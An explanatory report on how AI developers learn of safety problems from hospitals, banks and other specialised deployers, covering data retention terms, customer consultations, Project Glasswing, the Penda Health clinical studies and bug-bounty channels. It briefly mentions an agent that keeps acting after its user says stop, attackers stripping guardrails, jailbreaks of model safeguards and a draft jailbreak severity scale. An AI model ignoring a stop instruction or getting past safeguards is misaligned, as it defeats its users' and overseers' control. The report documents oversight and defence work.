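# How AI developers gather safety-relevant feedback from specialised enterprise deployers

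## What a specialised deployer is and what the developer can see

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train general AI models and sell access to them. Hospitals, banks, law firms and government agencies use these models for narrow, expert work, often on material they have a duty to keep confidential. A model can fail at this work in ways its developer never saw in testing, and the developer can correct only the failures it learns about. Which failures it learns about depends first on whose computers process the text, how long they store it and who may read it.

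In a typical case, the South West London Acute Provider Collaborative, a partnership of NHS hospital trusts, is introducing a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the clinical notes. The law firm Mills & Reeve puts the rollout at 10,000 clinicians in the first year and 20,000 over four years. The vendor, an Australian company called Lyrebird Health, runs both the transcription and the language model on Amazon Web Services (AWS), in the same region as the hospital. The fourth party is the developer that trained the language model. The vendor chooses that developer and can later switch to another. Plume IA, a Quebec company with a similar tool, uses Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from many developers. AWS's *Reclaiming time for patient care using Amazon Bedrock with Plume IA* promotes the freedom to try other models as costs and capabilities change, and it names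 no developer.

In London, a doctor who finds a wrong dose in a draft note has two companies between her and the people who could retrain the model. There are fewer when a hospital builds its own tool. Banner Health, an American hospital system, built an assistant called BannerWise on Anthropic's model Claude, also through Bedrock. Anthropic stresses in its case study that patient data never leaves Banner's AWS environment.

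### The parties

The developer is the company that trains a general AI model and offers it to others. A deployer puts a model to use in its own work or product. A specialised deployer does so in a narrow field that has its own expertise and often its own confidentiality rules. Examples are a hospital trust, a bank's fraud team, and a defence agency on a classified network. An intermediary is a cloud platform or software vendor that stands between developer and deployer. One company can hold two of these roles. Lyrebird, for example, is an intermediary for the hospitals and also a deployer, because it puts a developer's model into its own product. Specialised use is usually compared with general-purpose use, in which a broad public uses a model for many kinds of task, mostly through the developer's own apps.

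Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups. Its voluntary *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) calls developers "model providers" and divides the middle of the chain differently, into model adapters, hosting services and application developers. It recommends that model providers keep monitoring their models after release, including for risks that arise when someone combines a model with other systems, and that they open secure channels through which outsiders can report incidents.

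### What can go wrong

Harmful errors are the most obvious problem. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists incorrect information and missing critical information among the clinical hazards of note-writing tools. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, using other software) can also take actions that nobody authorised. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of a system that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop.

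A deployer's own staff or customers can also misuse the model. An attacker using stolen credentials can look much the same to a developer, because the traffic comes from a legitimate customer's account. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* lists several warning signs, including a user who logs in from a new location and removes the guardrails, the content filters that a customer has configured.

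Safeguards such as filters can fail by letting dangerous requests through or by stopping a security analyst or a police force from doing legitimate work. AWS warns public-sector customers that developers restrict uses such as biometric identification and predictive policing, and that they may grant exceptions to some of these restrictions but not others. Exception requests are a kind of feedback, since developers learn from them what agencies want to do.

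Most of the safety storage described below is meant to detect misuse. A note that leaves out a penicillin allergy doesn't break any usage policy, and it will probably not be flagged by a safety classifier, the automated system that labels prompts or outputs as possibly harmful. So a developer could store the full text of a harmful error for 30 days without noticing it.

### Four routes to a model

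A law firm that buys ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude Enterprise gets the developer's own app on business terms, and the developer processes the data. By default OpenAI does not train on business customers' inputs or outputs, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, and qualifying organisations can set how long OpenAI keeps them. Chats, files and projects in Claude's business apps follow the customer's retention setting unless a user deletes them sooner. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, however, transcripts of sessions on users' own machines, for instance in the programming tool Claude Code, are kept for six years unless the customer has set a finite period. Anthropic may also keep a chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it. Both companies' terms are more precise about storage than about which employees may open an ordinary business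 chat.

A deployer's own programs can send prompts and receive answers directly through the developer's API (application programming interface). Here too the developer processes the data. OpenAI uses abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier results, to enforce its policies. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect OpenAI's services or anyone else from harm. Some features store more data. Uploaded files, for example, normally stay until the customer deletes them. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in.

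Anthropic promises never to train on retained API data without express permission, and states that by default it does not retain prompts and outputs. It makes an exception for Covered Models, its name for models whose capabilities bring extra rules on retention and access. Yet Anthropic also calls a 30-day setting "standard" and treats zero retention as a separate arrangement, so a deployer that needs certainty would need to check its contract. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six such models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos in versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and clearly sets a minimum retention period of 30 days on every platform. Anthropic says this is because some misuse can only be detected across many requests. Automated systems review the stored text by default.

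On a cloud platform, the processor, meaning the company that handles data on the customer's behalf, is usually the cloud company. A customer of Amazon Bedrock chooses a retention mode, subject to a minimum for each model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Claude Opus 4.8 can be used in a mode where AWS stores nothing, but for Claude Fable 5 and its successors AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and its staff may read them. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps only traffic flagged by a classifier, also for up to 30 days, and checks it automatically. The developer receives none of the text that AWS keeps for these models.

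These terms change quickly. In June 2026, under an earlier version of AWS's *Data retention*, customers could use Fable 5 on Bedrock only if they agreed to let AWS share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) quoted critics of this condition at the time. The June version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* also allowed AWS to share classifier metrics, without any text, with developers. The November version has no such sentence, so it is unclear whether developers still get these metrics.

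Google Cloud's logging rules vary by class of model. For ordinary Google models, it may log prompts for up to 90 days after a classifier flags something suspicious, and authorised employees may read them, though customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. For models it designates "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, it logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days. Google rules out training without the customer's permission in all these classes, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* states the same restriction.

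Google and Anthropic contradict each other about where retained data goes, and a hospital would want the answer in writing. Google Cloud tells customers that they must enable data sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5, while Anthropic tells them that retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment. Google's statement may date from the summer, when AWS had a similar rule, or it may apply only to the version of Claude on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages itself.

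Which company processes a deployer's data can vary within a single cloud. For OpenAI's models on Microsoft's platform, Foundry, Microsoft is the processor. It does not make prompts or outputs available to OpenAI, or let anyone train foundation models on them without the customer's permission. When Microsoft's monitoring detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample for review, first by automated means and then, if necessary, by Microsoft employees, who need a manager's approval each time. For Claude on Foundry, Anthropic is the processor. On Amazon's cloud, AWS processes Claude traffic on Bedrock, while Anthropic processes it on a separate product called Claude Platform on AWS.

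A vendor builds its product on one of the routes above, so that route's terms apply alongside the vendor's own contract. The medical note company Tandem Health lists Microsoft Azure as its supplier of cloud infrastructure and AI models, and includes health data and recordings in the data Azure processes. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London uses a note tool called TORTUS and tells patients that the company behind it holds no patient data and does not train on it. If so, even the vendor has little data to review when something goes wrong.

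The developer has a contract with the vendor or the vendor's cloud provider, so a hundred hospitals may appear to it as one account. Vendors can choose to tell the developer more about their customers. For example, Anthropic's user profiles feature lets a business customer send Anthropic metadata about its own end customers, without prompts or outputs.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

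Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract term under which the developer does not store prompts and outputs after answering, apart from stated exceptions. The developer has to approve it, and Anthropic enables it one organisation at a time.

Anthropic may keep content where the law requires it, or for up to two years where its automated systems have flagged it. It always keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its usage policy. For a bank with a ZDR contract, Anthropic therefore still has the classifier results, even when it has not kept the text.

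OpenAI staff cannot review content under zero data retention (ZDR), with one exception. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it retains images that a classifier flags as such for manual review. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular models for a particular customer, after written notice, where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep any content its classifiers flag and let people read it.

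A deployer can also lose ZDR coverage for some of its data by accident, because some features cannot work without storage. Anthropic's batch processing, which handles large jobs in the background, keeps data for 29 days, and its code execution tool keeps data for up to 30. Anthropic does not block ZDR customers from using these features, but ZDR does not cover the data they store. Anthropic is stricter about which features hospitals can use. Under its arrangement for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, it may store patient data with encryption, access controls and audit logs, but its API rejects most requests that involve a feature outside the agreement.

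Covered Models are not available under ZDR unless Anthropic expressly authorises it. Eligible customers can use the Fable models under ZDR for a limited time (on Bedrock, until 31 December 2026) while Anthropic prepares a scheme that lets customers hold the monitoring data themselves. Companies that build products on Claude may offer the same option to their own business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic.

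Storing less data can weaken safety monitoring, as at least one company acknowledges. Microsoft lets approved customers switch off storage and human review, but warns them that it may then detect abuse less accurately. It does not say how much accuracy is lost.

The table compares the routes. The developer "can see" whatever the terms allow it to access, which is much more than its staff will ever read.

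| Route | Terms and date | Processor | Stored by default | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT business apps | OpenAI, 26 June 2026 | OpenAI | Content, for a period that qualifying customers can set | Content while stored |
| Claude business apps | Anthropic, 10 November 2026 | Anthropic | Content, for the period the customer sets | Content while stored; flagged chats for up to 2 years |
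| OpenAI API | OpenAI, 6 November 2026 | OpenAI | Abuse monitoring logs, 30 days | Content and classifier results; under ZDR, safety signals and flagged child abuse images |
| Claude API | Anthropic, 10 November 2026 | Anthropic | Covered Models: content, 30 days. Others: no content, with exceptions by feature | Stored content; under ZDR, classifier results and flagged content |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS, 23 November 2026; AWS, 4 November 2026 | AWS | Claude Fable: all content, 30 days. Most OpenAI models: flagged content, 30 days | No content |
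| Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google Cloud, 23 November 2026 | Google | "Advanced AI" models: all content, 30 days | For Fable 5, Google and Anthropic disagree |
| Microsoft Foundry, OpenAI models | Microsoft, 1 May 2026 | Microsoft | Samples of suspected abuse | No content |
| Vendor's product | The vendor's contract | Vendor and its suppliers | Varies | The vendor's traffic, on the terms of the route beneath |

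### Content, metadata, safety signals and outcomes

Suppose the tool drafts a note of a consultation and omits a drug allergy. The content is the transcript that went into the model and the draft that came out. The metadata shows which account sent the request, when, to which model, and how much text it involved. A safety signal is a short record that monitoring has flagged something, and it might give a category and a severity but not the underlying text. In this case there would probably be no signal, because nothing in the exchange resembles abuse. Knowledge of outcomes means knowing whether the doctor caught the omission and whether the patient received the drug.

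The line between customer content and other data is not always clear. OpenAI counts support requests and the schemas that customers write for structured answers as "system data", which falls outside its definition of customer content, although a careless customer could put a patient's details in either. Anthropic warns hospitals not to put such details in schemas, because it caches schemas separately and without the protection it gives to prompts. OpenAI also counts classifier results as metadata, but it matters a great deal for safety whether a developer knows only that a bank sent 4,000 requests, or also that a classifier marked nine of them as possible fraud.

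Retention settings govern the first three kinds of information but have almost no effect on what the developer can learn about outcomes. Doctors who use Plume IA check each draft before it enters the patient's record, and they make any corrections in the vendor's software or the hospital's files. The developer could store every prompt for a year and still not learn of a correction unless someone at the hospital or the vendor passed it on.

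## Learning through working relationships and joint studies

Large customers can pass corrections to the developer through an account manager or a support desk. Some can also raise them with any of the developer's engineers who work on their project, in a consultation, during early access to a model, or through a joint study with the developer's researchers.

### Who talks to whom

The account team is the usual first contact. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, for example, directs customers with questions about the company's new monitoring scheme to their account team. The caller is more likely to be an IT or security manager than the nurse or lawyer who saw the bad output. The caller can describe the problem but can share the prompt itself only if the employer's confidentiality rules allow it. The account manager can't retrain a model or adjust a safety classifier, so he has to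 persuade someone who can. Because he also has a contract to renew, he has good reason to press a complaint that threatens the renewal, but much less reason to press one about an odd answer that the customer has already worked around.

Some developers send engineers, known as forward-deployed engineers, to work inside a customer's project. These engineers talk to the people who use the tool, see the prompts and the software around the model, and can often fix a bad prompt the same day. Once the local fix works, nobody needs to tell the team that trains the model, so a safety lesson can get lost. The customer's confidentiality terms may also forbid engineers from sharing examples with the developer.

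Developers can also give lighter technical help. OpenAI advised Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, on developing its AI assistant, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to have technical staff work alongside US government evaluators as they test new models before release.

In a customer advisory group, senior staff from several customers talk to the people who design the developer's products and safeguards, and who can act on what they hear. These designers will mostly hear requirements and objections, though, since a bank is unlikely to describe its own failures in front of its competitors. They may also miss problems that affect only customers outside the group.

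OpenAI also has outside physicians judge model outputs directly. By the time it launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, more than 260 licensed physicians practising in 60 countries had reviewed over 600,000 outputs, and OpenAI later put the total above 700,000. For a feature that connects ChatGPT to patient records, the physicians gave 4,363 ratings across 27 clinical uses, such as reviewing a patient's medication. They can spot a wrong dose, which no misuse filter would catch, but because they are reviewing examples, they can't know what happened to a particular hospital's patients. OpenAI says their feedback has informed model training and safety mitigations, but it does not link specific findings to specific changes.

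Early-access programmes let selected customers use a model or feature before its general release. They report bugs, blocked legitimate work and unexpected capabilities to the product team while changes are still easy to make. These customers are probably the most technically skilled, so they may never run into the problems a small clinic would have.

A joint evaluation is more formal than the other working relationships. The deployer's experts and the developer's researchers agree on what to measure, collect cases and rate them. This can produce evidence about outcomes, which the other relationships seldom provide. It is also slower, taking months or years, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results come out.

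### The consultation behind Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule began with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic acknowledges in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use a model on those terms. On 1 September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the scheme that lets customers hold the retained data themselves. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* presents this as a policy change that followed concerns from business users.

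Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 customers in fields such as finance, healthcare, law and the public sector, and with the three big cloud companies. It spoke with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank classed as globally systemically important. It also consulted the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (ARC), whose members include the security chiefs of large American banks such as Goldman Sachs, Citi and Wells Fargo. According to a testimonial that apparently comes from ARC, eight of its members worked with Anthropic on who should hold the data and the encryption keys, what automated review could see, and when, if ever, a person might look at the data.

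Anthropic reports three main concerns and the design choice that answered each of them.

Companies already monitor their own staff for insider risk, and they wanted help doing the same for AI agents. They were less sure that Anthropic's automated monitoring would meet their regulators' standards. Under the new scheme, warning signals go directly to the customer, whose staff review what the system detected.

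The second difficulty was data storage. For each additional company that holds sensitive data, a bank has to notify its own customers, update contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and audit. Anthropic therefore lets customers keep the data in their existing cloud account, under their own keys.

Customers also objected to Anthropic's employees reading flagged text. Strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, and customers already have staff trained and cleared to read them. The scheme requires no human review by Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says that customers objected to who the reviewer was, never to review itself. That fits Anthropic's account, but Anthropic chose which objections to publish, and a customer who disliked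 all monitoring might have described the talks differently.

This change to a safeguard is documented, with a reason for each part, but the three concerns are about what kind of monitoring customers will accept, not about outputs that harmed somebody. The change also leaves Anthropic with less information, because the customer's staff will now review flagged exchanges and decide whether they were misuse.

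OpenAI's account of its consultation is much vaguer. On 19 August 2026, thirteen days before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI previewed a similar scheme called Private Safety Processing, which it was testing with early customers. OpenAI says customers across industries, regions and company sizes shaped the scheme and asked for predictability about how their content would be protected. It doesn't link any feature to a specific objection, so readers can't tell what customers' comments changed. Because the two rivals previewed similar designs within a fortnight, competition may explain some of what they both attribute to customer feedback.

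### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is an early-access programme for cyber defence. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had not released the model to the public because it did not think any company's safeguards were strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each new organisation must meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets access.

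Neither Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, nor Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions a duty on partners to report back, though the partners' contracts may contain one. Either way, partners have told Anthropic a good deal. After a month they had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. A partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

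Nearly all of this information is about the partners' software. It also gives Anthropic evidence of how capable the model is, which bears on whether to release it. But a count of bugs found doesn't show how often the model was wrong, and the best figures on that come from a separate exercise that Anthropic ran.

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, then checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating, so the model had overstated the severity of about 28% of the findings checked. A developer can act on figures like these, for instance by training the model to judge severity better, although Anthropic does not report having done so.

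The details of most findings remain secret because Anthropic follows the industry convention of publishing them 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The delay gives people time to update their software before attackers can use a flaw. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who are often volunteers, and they had patched 75 of them.

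In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complains that almost nothing has been patched and that Anthropic asks the public to trust it instead of releasing details. He also rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. The low number of patches has a fairly ordinary explanation, since most of the 90-day periods were still running and the maintainers had more reports than they could handle. His complaint about details has more support. Garrity (2026), who tracks the project for the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic did not update the ledger of disclosures it published on 22 May until about the beginning of September.

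Feedback changed the programme. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of people, and some asked it to report bugs more slowly so they had time to write patches. Anthropic partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers sort through the reports. In June Anthropic said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them. It also let the security teams of qualifying customers request the instructions and software that it and its partners had built for Mythos, which the teams can use with Anthropic's public models.

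These are changes to tools and procedures. The programme's partners are also helping with something closer to the model's own safeguards. In June, after a report from Amazon about a way around Fable 5's safeguards had led to a new safety classifier, Anthropic began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners are working on it too. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

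- how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

The scale was still a proposal when Anthropic described it at the end of June. Anthropic would use the score to decide how quickly it must respond, and for the worst class it would begin deploying preliminary defences as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

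### Whose complaints get through

Anthropic's consultation reached Fortune 100 companies, but a law firm with six partners probably gets its model through a vendor. Some vendors took part, including Rogo, which sells AI to financial institutions, and their testimonials for the scheme cite their clients' needs. But a vendor also wants to offer the newest model as early as it can, and its most cautious client might have asked for something different. The design also suits large organisations because a bank has a security team to receive warnings about suspicious use, whereas a small practice may have nobody.

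How developers filter feedback internally is harder to study, because outsiders never see the messages that account managers don't pass on. The filtering probably favours problems that block sales. The 30-day retention rule blocked sales to some regulated customers, and Anthropic announced a remedy within three months. A hospital whose tool occasionally leaves an allergy out of a note has no comparable leverage unless it threatens to stop using the tool.

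Published testimonials deserve particular caution. More than a dozen accompany Anthropic's announcement, and none is critical. One comes from FIS, which supplies technology to banks and also tests Anthropic's models through Project Glasswing. An executive at KPMG, another of the firms Anthropic consulted, has since given an interview about frontier AI and safeguards for Anthropic's collection of customer stories. These people may well mean what they say, but a customer dissatisfied with the talks would be unlikely to appear on the same page.

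Without close work with experts, a developer has few ways to find out whether an output did any harm, which is a strong reply to these objections. The developer may have the text in its logs, but only the clinic can phone the patient a week later and ask how she is. That may justify the close work even if it favours the customers who are willing and able to do it. The study at Penda Health is a good test of this argument because it documents both the harm and what people learned from it.

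### OpenAI and Penda Health

Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice, see most of the patients. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into the software its clinicians use to write notes. Whenever a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the tool sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It then shows a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for optional advice, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, but the clinician makes the final decision.

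*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't. Penda assigned it at random to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it only recorded the alerts it would have shown. A panel of 108 physicians read a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and marked the errors.

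From March 2025, after a month in which clinicians got used to the tool, those who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed on whether it contained an error, so these figures are less reliable than they look. When Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% in the group with the tool were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer.

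OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians, took part in the analysis and employs several of the authors, so it was not a neutral observer. The headline number of 39,849 visits is also slightly wrong, since the two groups in the study's table add up to 39,579. OpenAI's announcement lists 20,859 visits in the group with the tool, while the study lists 20,589, so somebody probably swapped two digits.

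#### What changed during the rollout

The most useful safety information came from watching people work. An early version of the tool gave its advice when the patient moved to another room, such as the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to change, so Penda had the advice appear earlier, when the clinician left a field in the patient's record. Engineers also changed a rule after finding in testing that acknowledging one red alert could set off another, trapping clinicians in a series of pop-ups.

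More faults appeared once clinicians were using the tool with patients. Penda's staff sat with clinicians at every clinic and found that answers were arriving too late because so many requests were going to the model at once. They rewrote the code to bring the average wait below three seconds. Clinicians also complained about alerts for missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda doesn't routinely take, and about requests for tests that the clinics couldn't perform. Penda adjusted the model's instructions in response.

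Clinicians also rated 12.5% of the 155,450 answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and about 5% of those ratings were negative. In the first two weeks, while Penda was still rewriting the instructions, about 13% were negative.

To see whether clinicians acted on the advice, which the buttons couldn't show, Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first month the share was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians with the tool were mostly working as if they didn't have it. Penda appointed respected colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

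Korom and colleagues document each of these faults together with its remedy, which is rare in this field. Penda made all the changes itself, to its own instructions, software and training, and none altered GPT-4o. Retraining the model would not have made the alerts arrive sooner. But OpenAI gained a detailed account of how a sound model can fail in a busy clinic, which it could share with other hospitals.

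#### The safety reports

Any member of Penda's staff can file a safety report when a patient is harmed or nearly harmed. Staff filed twelve during the study, seven of them about patients in the group with the tool. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had created a new risk, but in three of the seven the tool had failed to suggest anything safer. Those three involved a child wrongly diagnosed with peptic ulcer, a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and an overlooked positive test for a stomach infection.

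Two patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain. The tool was running silently in the background and produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have access to the tool. It recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw this advice, because red alerts were not yet appearing reliably and Penda was not yet recording who acknowledged them.

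Someone at OpenAI who read only the logs of the second case would have found good advice and no sign of a problem. Connecting the death with an alert that may never have appeared on the screen required a report from the clinic and a review by people who knew how the software behaved that month. An abuse monitor would also not have flagged the three cases in which the tool missed something, just as it would not flag a draft note that left out an allergy.

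### The independent trial

A second study of the same tool was more independent of OpenAI. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, reports a randomised trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical guidance for building the tool but had no part in designing, analysing or publishing the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the study as one of the first randomised trials anywhere to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes rather than clinicians' performance.

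| | First study | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | 22 April to 16 July 2025 |
| Size | 15 clinics, 106 clinicians, 39,579 visits | 16 clinics, 103 clinicians, 9,691 patients |
| Main measure | Errors that physicians found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Failure in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without; no significant difference |
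| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |
| OpenAI's part in the research | Choice of physicians, analysis and reporting | None |

Treatment failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which a reader could easily mistake for a fall in the count. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told the broadcaster that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people because treatment so rarely fails in primary care.

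The trial did confirm that clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed the tool's advice in 1,000 red alerts and judged it unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42, and clearly so in 11 of those. Clinicians had ignored the advice entirely in 232 cases. The panel considered the clinician's choice to follow or ignore the advice justified in only 284 of the 1,000, so clinicians' responses to the alerts were a large part of the remaining risk. There were 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

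Interviews can show whether correct advice was also useful, which neither the ratings nor the buttons captured. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public that the recommendations help her about half of the time and are seldom wrong. In the first study, clinicians gave a thumbs-up to about 95% of the answers they rated, but a thumbs-up may have meant only that the advice was correct, even if the clinician already knew it.

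OpenAI can make only limited use of the results because the trial tested GPT-4o as it was in May 2025, and the company had moved on to much newer models by the time the results appeared in summer 2026. The individual cases may stay useful for longer. Agweyu and colleagues plan to put de-identified notes, the tool's answers and the expert scores for 2,000 visits in a public repository within a year of publication, where OpenAI's competitors can also study them.

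## Problem reports from deployers and what happens to them

A problem report is a deployer's account of a harmful output, an unsafe action or a safeguard failure. Penda's clinics had a procedure for safety reports and people who reviewed each one, but a report meant for the developer has to go through more steps. Someone has to notice the problem, decide whom to tell and supply evidence. The developer then has to reproduce the fault, judge its severity, fix it and reply. A report can stall at any of these steps. Laws require some of these reports, but most are voluntary.

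### Noticing a problem

In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied people who build software on models trained by others. They interviewed 18 of these developers for about an hour each. Thirteen came from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where the researchers had contacted 667 people, and five came from their own contacts. They then surveyed 86 practitioners and classified 874 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms.

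The survey asked how often people carried out eight safety practices, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (a critical priority). Collecting users' feedback about safety had the lowest average score, 2.86, and 12.8% of respondents never did it. Half of the interviewees mentioned collecting such feedback, for example by reading app store reviews, but there are no such reviews for internal tools like a hospital's.

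Builders may also be looking for the wrong problems. Survey respondents rated careless or unintended use, which includes trusting the output too much, as less important than any other concern, though its score was still high at 4.21 out of 5. It played a part in 30.9% of the incidents in the database, while unreliable models played a part in 50.3%. These percentages don't apply to hospitals or banks, because the database also covers incidents such as self-driving cars running red lights.

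Several difficulties people described would keep them from recognising a fault. One interviewee complained that "there is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough". Others said they had no safety specialist, or struggled to reproduce a problem after seeing it. When survey respondents rated how far they agreed that each difficulty was real, lack of staff and poor documentation of models got the highest average scores, both 4.26 out of 5. Eight interviewees relied on model suppliers to follow good safety practice. People who trust a supplier that much will probably suspect their own work first. One interviewee said his team began by checking whether it had made a mistake in fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a task.

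None of the themes Gao and colleagues drew from their interviews concerns reporting faults to the model's developer. Their research questions didn't specifically cover such reports, so this is weak evidence that nobody makes them. But the interviewees described rewriting prompts, retraining models and switching to other models, any of which can solve the builder's problem without the developer hearing about it.

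### Deciding whom to tell

A doctor who finds a wrong dose in a draft note would normally contact her hospital's IT desk or the software vendor. The vendor can open a support ticket with its cloud provider or, if it has a direct contract, with the developer. Developers also have their own reporting channels. Some accept reports of faults in the model's behaviour, while others accept only reports of security flaws, such as a bug that exposes other customers' data.

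Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* listed three formal channels for reporting problems in July 2026. A web form takes reports of security vulnerabilities. Paid bounty programmes on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers, cover security flaws and weaknesses in the safety classifiers. Users can report safety issues and jailbreaks to a dedicated mailbox. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), staff also often hear of strange behaviour through the thumbs-down button in its apps or social media posts.

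OpenAI takes complaints about ChatGPT's answers through a feedback form. The bug bounty it opened in April 2023 paid for reports of security flaws and excluded the content of model answers. In March 2026 it added a Safety Bug Bounty, which covers some harmful actions by agents. Google made a similar distinction when it opened its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. Google pays researchers who show that an attacker can make an AI product take a harmful action on a victim's account, but it directs reports of jailbreaks and bad content to the feedback buttons in its products.

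| Developer | Entry point | Accepts faults in model behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety mailbox, thumbs-down button | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security disclosure form | No |
| Anthropic | HackerOne bounties | Only ways past safeguards |
| OpenAI | Feedback form | Yes |
| OpenAI | Bug bounty (2023 rules) | No |
| OpenAI | Safety Bug Bounty (2026) | Some harmful actions by agents |
| Google | Feedback buttons | Yes |
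| Google | AI Vulnerability Reward Program (2025 rules) | Only harmful actions that an attacker can trigger |

Programmes that pay for reports mostly cover attacks. A researcher who submits a jailbreak to a bounty programme expects a decision because money depends on it. A report that a model gave the wrong dose should go through the mailbox or the thumbs-down button, and neither has a published promise of a reply.

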